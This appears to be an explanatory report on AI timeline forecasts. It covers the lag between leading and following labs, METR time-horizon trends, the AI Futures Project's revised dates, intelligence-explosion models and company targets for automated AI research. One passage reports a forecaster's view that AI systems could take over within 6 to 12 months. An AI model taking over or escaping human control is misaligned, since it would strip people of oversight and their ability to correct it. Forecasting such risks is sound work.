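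Keeping a model from the public may not keep its abilities rare for long. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organizations working on cyber-defense. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up, as Epoch AI's index still puts it five points below Mythos Preview. But ordinary customers could not send questions to Mythos Preview, so Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.3, probably got most of the way without using its answers.

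Whether a single project could win depends more on the gap between the richest companies than on their lead over open-weight models. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, three points below the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No company had a large lead among the models that outsiders could test.

### When the leader doubles its pace

A short lag can become a large gap if the leader speeds up. Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader starts to improve twice as fast as before. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as would have taken two years at the old pace. If the follower keeps the old pace, it falls another 12 months behind, so the gap grows to 15 months of progress at that pace.

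The usual measure of lag would give a much smaller number. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In this example, the leader passed level 9 seven and a half months ago, but the follower will need 15 more months to reach level 24 at its current pace. A reported lag of seven and a half months would therefore be correct but make the follower's position look better than it is.

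A follower can copy the leader's extra progress, but only after a delay. After a year, the leader has made 12 months more progress than it would have at the old pace. A follower that needs three months to copy anything can by then have copied only the extra progress from the leader's first nine months.

| What the follower does | Follower's level after a year | Gap, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
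| Copies nothing | 9 | 15 |
| Copies half of the leader's extra progress, three months late | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| Copies all of the extra progress, three months late | 18 | 6 |
| Reaches each of the leader's levels a month and a half late | 21 | 3 |

If the leader doubles its speed, even a follower that copies everything with a three-month delay falls from three to six months behind, because the leader now makes what used to be six months of progress in that time. To keep the gap at three months, the follower must halve its delay. If the leader became ten times as fast, the delay would have to fall to about nine days.

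Training time limits how short the delay can be. Even a company that learns a new method on the day a rival releases a model may need about three months to train its own model with that method, unless better algorithms shorten training.

A follower can also use AI to speed up its own research. If its slightly weaker models make it 1.8 times as fast as before, it ends the year only 5.4 months behind without copying anything. Good models, whether its own, open-weight or rented from the leader, can therefore help it as much as access to the leader's methods.

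Reasoning models are a real example of a leader speeding up. After September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's general index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An open-weight developer that had ignored reasoning would have fallen about 13 points further behind by May 2026. Open-weight models actually trailed by an average of 8 points between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Copying largely kept up in this case, but the idea being copied was simple enough to state in one sentence.

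### When copying can keep up

Copying works best when progress comes from methods that are easy to describe and test on a small scale. Followers also need enough chips to use those methods and access to models not much weaker than the leader's, and staff must be able to move between companies. As research speeds up, followers must copy faster. If these conditions hold, a leader may get a few months ahead but will struggle to keep widening the gap. Hanson expected this result when information leaks easily.

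Copying the leader's methods won't let a rival catch up when the leader's main advantage is the number of automated researchers it can run. The rival might know all of those methods and still have only a tenth of the chips. Epoch AI warns that leading companies could widen the gap by running more of the best AI systems to do their own research, even if their advantage in computing power stays the same. The gap would grow even faster if the leader kept each new model private until it had built the next.

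A company with almost as many chips as the leader may keep up, because it can run its own automated researchers and use an idea as soon as it hears of it. A small group of rich companies could therefore stay close together while start-ups and most open-weight developers fall behind.

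## How soon it could lead to general intelligence

A company a few months behind the leader can probably catch up if automated AI research is ten years away, but may not have time if it is one year away. Forecasts made since 2023 range from 2027 to 2047 and beyond, partly because forecasters predicted different events. Some estimated when AI will do AI research without people. Others estimated how long it would then take to reach general intelligence or superintelligence, or how likely progress is to accelerate.

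They also disagree about whether automated AI research or general intelligence will come first. The AI Futures Project expects companies to automate AI research first, and the automated researchers to then build an AI that matches top experts at everything else. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, describes another possible route, in which AI progress comes largely from buying more chips. In that case, companies would either reach general intelligence during the current build-up or wait many years for it, because further expansion after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If AI research requires as much persuasion and office politics as Ball thinks, the first AI able to do the whole job may already be generally intelligent.

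### Extrapolating the time horizon

The simplest way to forecast automated research is to extend the trend in METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. The test has more than one hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR times skilled professionals on most of them. Each AI agent tries every task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time humans take, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

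GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do rather than how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

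METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old tasks. *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 combined, and three months for models from 2025 alone.

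A few months' difference in the doubling time can move the forecast by years. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000, roughly a working year, would take about seven more doublings. That would happen around January 2028 with a doubling time of three months, August 2028 with four and May 2030 with seven.

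Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI needs to automate AI research. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI would make a company's research about twice as fast once models could do six-month tasks, in early 2028. METR's assessment found that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast in October 2026. Even with a three-month doubling time, the horizon would have been only about 64 hours by then. Either AI can speed up research this much with a horizon much shorter than six months, or something else caused much of Anthropic's acceleration.

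The trend could also slow. Companies improved their models quickly by putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, but they can't keep multiplying that amount once it is a large share of the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this would slow growth in 2026 or 2027, but its median estimate for reaching general intelligence, which it roughly equated with human-level ability, was still three years. Readers pointed out that the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, so some of the latest rise may be measurement noise.

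AI performance on long tasks is now hard to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable. Measuring a one-month horizon would require many tasks that each take an expert about a month. Each task must also be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

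Statistical choices add some error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, that is less than six weeks of progress.

The choice of tasks matters much more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies. At the same doubling time, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress, and a factor of two or three equals four to six months. Extrapolating METR's results could therefore give a date more than a year too late for the parts of AI research that are easiest to check, and several months too early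 for ordinary work inside an AI company.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has tried to model the whole path from coding to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their scenario in the single year they considered most likely for general intelligence, but their median estimates were later.

By December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that he had moved it to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new measurements, and that Lifland's median had moved by a similar amount.

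In August, the AI Futures Project added two methods because nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift at the leading companies was 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI, and that this gain doubled every five months. He put the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20, a gain of 19, which is about 4.2 doublings away. At that rate, an Automated Coder would arrive in 21 months, in May 2028.

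This result depends most on the doubling time. The forecasters calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from Anthropic's staff surveys, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in their full model, would delay it by only three or four months.

Forecasts based on time horizon, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three extend trends from the same few years.

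Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated from it that using AI made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This matches the ratio between METR's central figures, which were 2.0 times the old pace with AI and about 1.2 times without it. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

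All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They currently define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35-65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their simple methods, which extend recent growth in research taste, automation or uplift, put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives a median date of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The date is later if they also require a 1.2-fold speedup in May, because the speedup would then have grown more slowly than in most of those simulations.

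METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecasters, so these methods do not independently confirm a date in 2027. METR also thought the overall acceleration could be only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its own contribution would be about 1.2-fold rather than 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

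METR's *Notes* include a much later forecast from a similar approach. In February 2026, Kwa simplified the AI Futures model to eight parameters and predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032.

### From automated research to general intelligence

In the November forecasts, general intelligence follows soon after a superhuman researcher. In August, the AI Futures Project had made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasting model, because a company has to train a new AI to benefit from many software improvements. To allow for unforeseen delays, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and an AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in a quarter of his simulations. He capped many of the slower takeoffs at two, five or ten years to account for automated chip research and production, which the forecasting model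 omits.

In their 2025 paper for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the progress that came from more chips. Their estimates depend mainly on how much the first fully automated researchers speed up progress, on the returns to research, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

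Making three years of progress in one year means averaging three times the old pace. If METR is right, Anthropic has already doubled its pace with people still directing the research. However, Anthropic's chip supply is still growing, while Davidson and Houlden's estimate covers only gains from software.

How far software can improve is very uncertain. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman doubts an estimate that implies an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Tillman and Davidson also discuss whether AI might excel in the laboratory but not in the real world. A company would then have superhuman AI researchers without having general intelligence. Davidson doesn't expect this problem to stop an intelligence explosion.

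Some forecasters expect much shorter timelines. Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. In 2018, Christiano had argued for a gradual takeoff.

### Whether progress would keep accelerating

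Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that full automation of research is closer than he had thought, since AI already speeds up research more, and is improving faster, than he expected. He considers them only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence, because it could still slow down after research is automated.

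A software explosion requires the feedback loop to strengthen while the supply of chips stays fixed. METR observed a company whose chip supply was growing, so it could not test that condition directly. But according to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

Growth in computing power may have made past software progress look better than it was, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. A company that compared measurements of the method's benefit taken years apart could mistake the effect of more chips for better research. Davidson guesses that companies measure algorithms every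 few months, when computing power has changed little, so he thinks this weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion only slightly. He has asked companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

Other experts remain doubtful, including many of the academics Field and colleagues interviewed. In September, before METR published its assessment, Naam set out a sceptical view in the essay *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

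### What the companies have said

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a chance of at least 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that a person could tell such a system to "make a better version of yourself" and it would do so without help. His forecast is about automated research, since the successor would not have to be generally intelligent or even much better than its predecessor.

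Anthropic had also predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing in the autumn of 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. But it has not said how close it is to fully autonomous improvement, as ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) pointed out in September.

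According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI set two targets in October 2025, when Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target.

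The target had become somewhat easier to meet. In March, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", Transformer reported. The September definition requires only well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI's agents can probably do these, though they still often need help.

The evidence for acceleration is weaker. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day, and researchers were running more experiments than ever. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown, and an agent's working day is worth less than a person's. OpenAI reported that its staff thought agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but it did not measure the overall effect.

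Pachocki described a "fully automated" researcher for March 2028, while OpenAI's September post describes one that works under human supervision. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher would be able to set its own research questions. That would be a large step beyond the intern.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys and forecasting platforms usually ask when general intelligence will arrive by any route, not just through self-improvement. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although an AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Such a large effect from the wording suggests that many respondents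 had no settled view.

On 4 September 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction platform Metaculus was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on a post by the AI Futures Project. Metaculus's main question on general AI also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. If the reader meant that question, the date may be later partly because of doubts about robotics rather than AI research. The comment predates METR's assessment, which led several forecasters to choose earlier dates.

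### The forecasts side by side

| Who | Date made | Event | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Survey |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | General intelligence | 2027 most likely, medians later | Scenario, trends and expert feedback |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | After automation, software alone brings over 3 years of progress in under 1 | About 60% | Growth model |
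| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | The same, but over 10 years of progress | About 20% | Growth model |
| Altman | October 2025 | Intern-level research assistant | By September 2026 (met, according to OpenAI) | Company target |
| Altman | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | Company target |
| Kwa | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | Around 2032 | Simplified AI Futures model |
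| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | Roughly human-level AI | Median of 3 years | Trend in time horizon |
| Cotra | By March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 10% by end of 2026 | Judgment |
| Clark | May 2026 | A model fully trains its successor | 60% or more by end of 2028 | Judgment from trends |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | AI Futures model, adjusted |
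| Metaculus | September 2026 | AGI, by the platform's own criteria | Median February 2033 | Combined public forecasts |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Several models and METR's assessment |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI does all white-collar work | 35-65% before 2028 | The same |

### Why the dates differ

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether AI caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. If it did, and AI's help keeps growing, dates in 2027 or 2028 follow fairly directly. If Anthropic mainly gained from a late start with reasoning training, its progress could stay fast without speeding up further, and the November forecasts moved too far.

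Forecasters also differ on how quickly AI will acquire research taste. The August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on problems with checkable answers. General intelligence will arrive early only if that skill carries over to choosing research whose value nobody can check for months.

The AI Futures Project also based its dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows down. A partial slowdown might delay progress less than expected. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the affected training work's use of computing power on Astra fell by 59% in a week. Increased use on other models offset about 85% of that reduction, so total use hardly changed. Researchers may still have lost time by using weaker models, but much of the research continued.

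### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Early in 2025, Greenblatt thought models could plausibly reach an eight-hour horizon by August, but they did not. He then concluded that full automation before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. He later found that he had greatly underestimated AI on easily checked programming tasks, where he had expected the horizon to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than 20.

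In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra considered her own forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). She also reconsidered her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, but found that case more ambiguous (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had given fully automated AI research a 10% chance of happening in 2026. With less than a month left, it looks unlikely, but one such outcome is little evidence of whether 10% was reasonable.

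Sceptics have also been wrong. In 2025, Ege Erdil told Transformer that AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering by itself, but within about a year agents were doing much harder engineering. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of being able to download and fine-tune an open language model on its own by 2028, and agents were already training models in experiments in 2026.

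In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. In August, they judged that the scenario had been right about coding automation and roughly right about China's lag, but wrong to predict that China would combine its AI projects by mid-2026. After METR's assessment, they estimated that AI's effect on research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario has therefore been a good guide to the direction of events, but the fact that events are ahead of it on one measure does not show that everything else will arrive early.

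### What the forecasters stand to gain

AI companies benefit when investors and recruits believe that automated research is near. Axios called Anthropic's announcement in May partly "a positioning play", since the company has built its brand on warning about AI. The statement in its stock-market filing deserves more weight, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But companies also use such filings to list anything that might go wrong, so the statement may reflect legal caution as much as what the company expects.

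The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and an early date makes that demand more urgent. But it has also published findings that weakened its case, including the slow pace it measured in early 2026. Erdil's company, Mechanize, makes training data for automating software engineering, and it may sell more if developers believe they still need a lot of data.

Forecasters on Metaculus have less to gain from any particular date, but most of them know only what the companies choose to publish.
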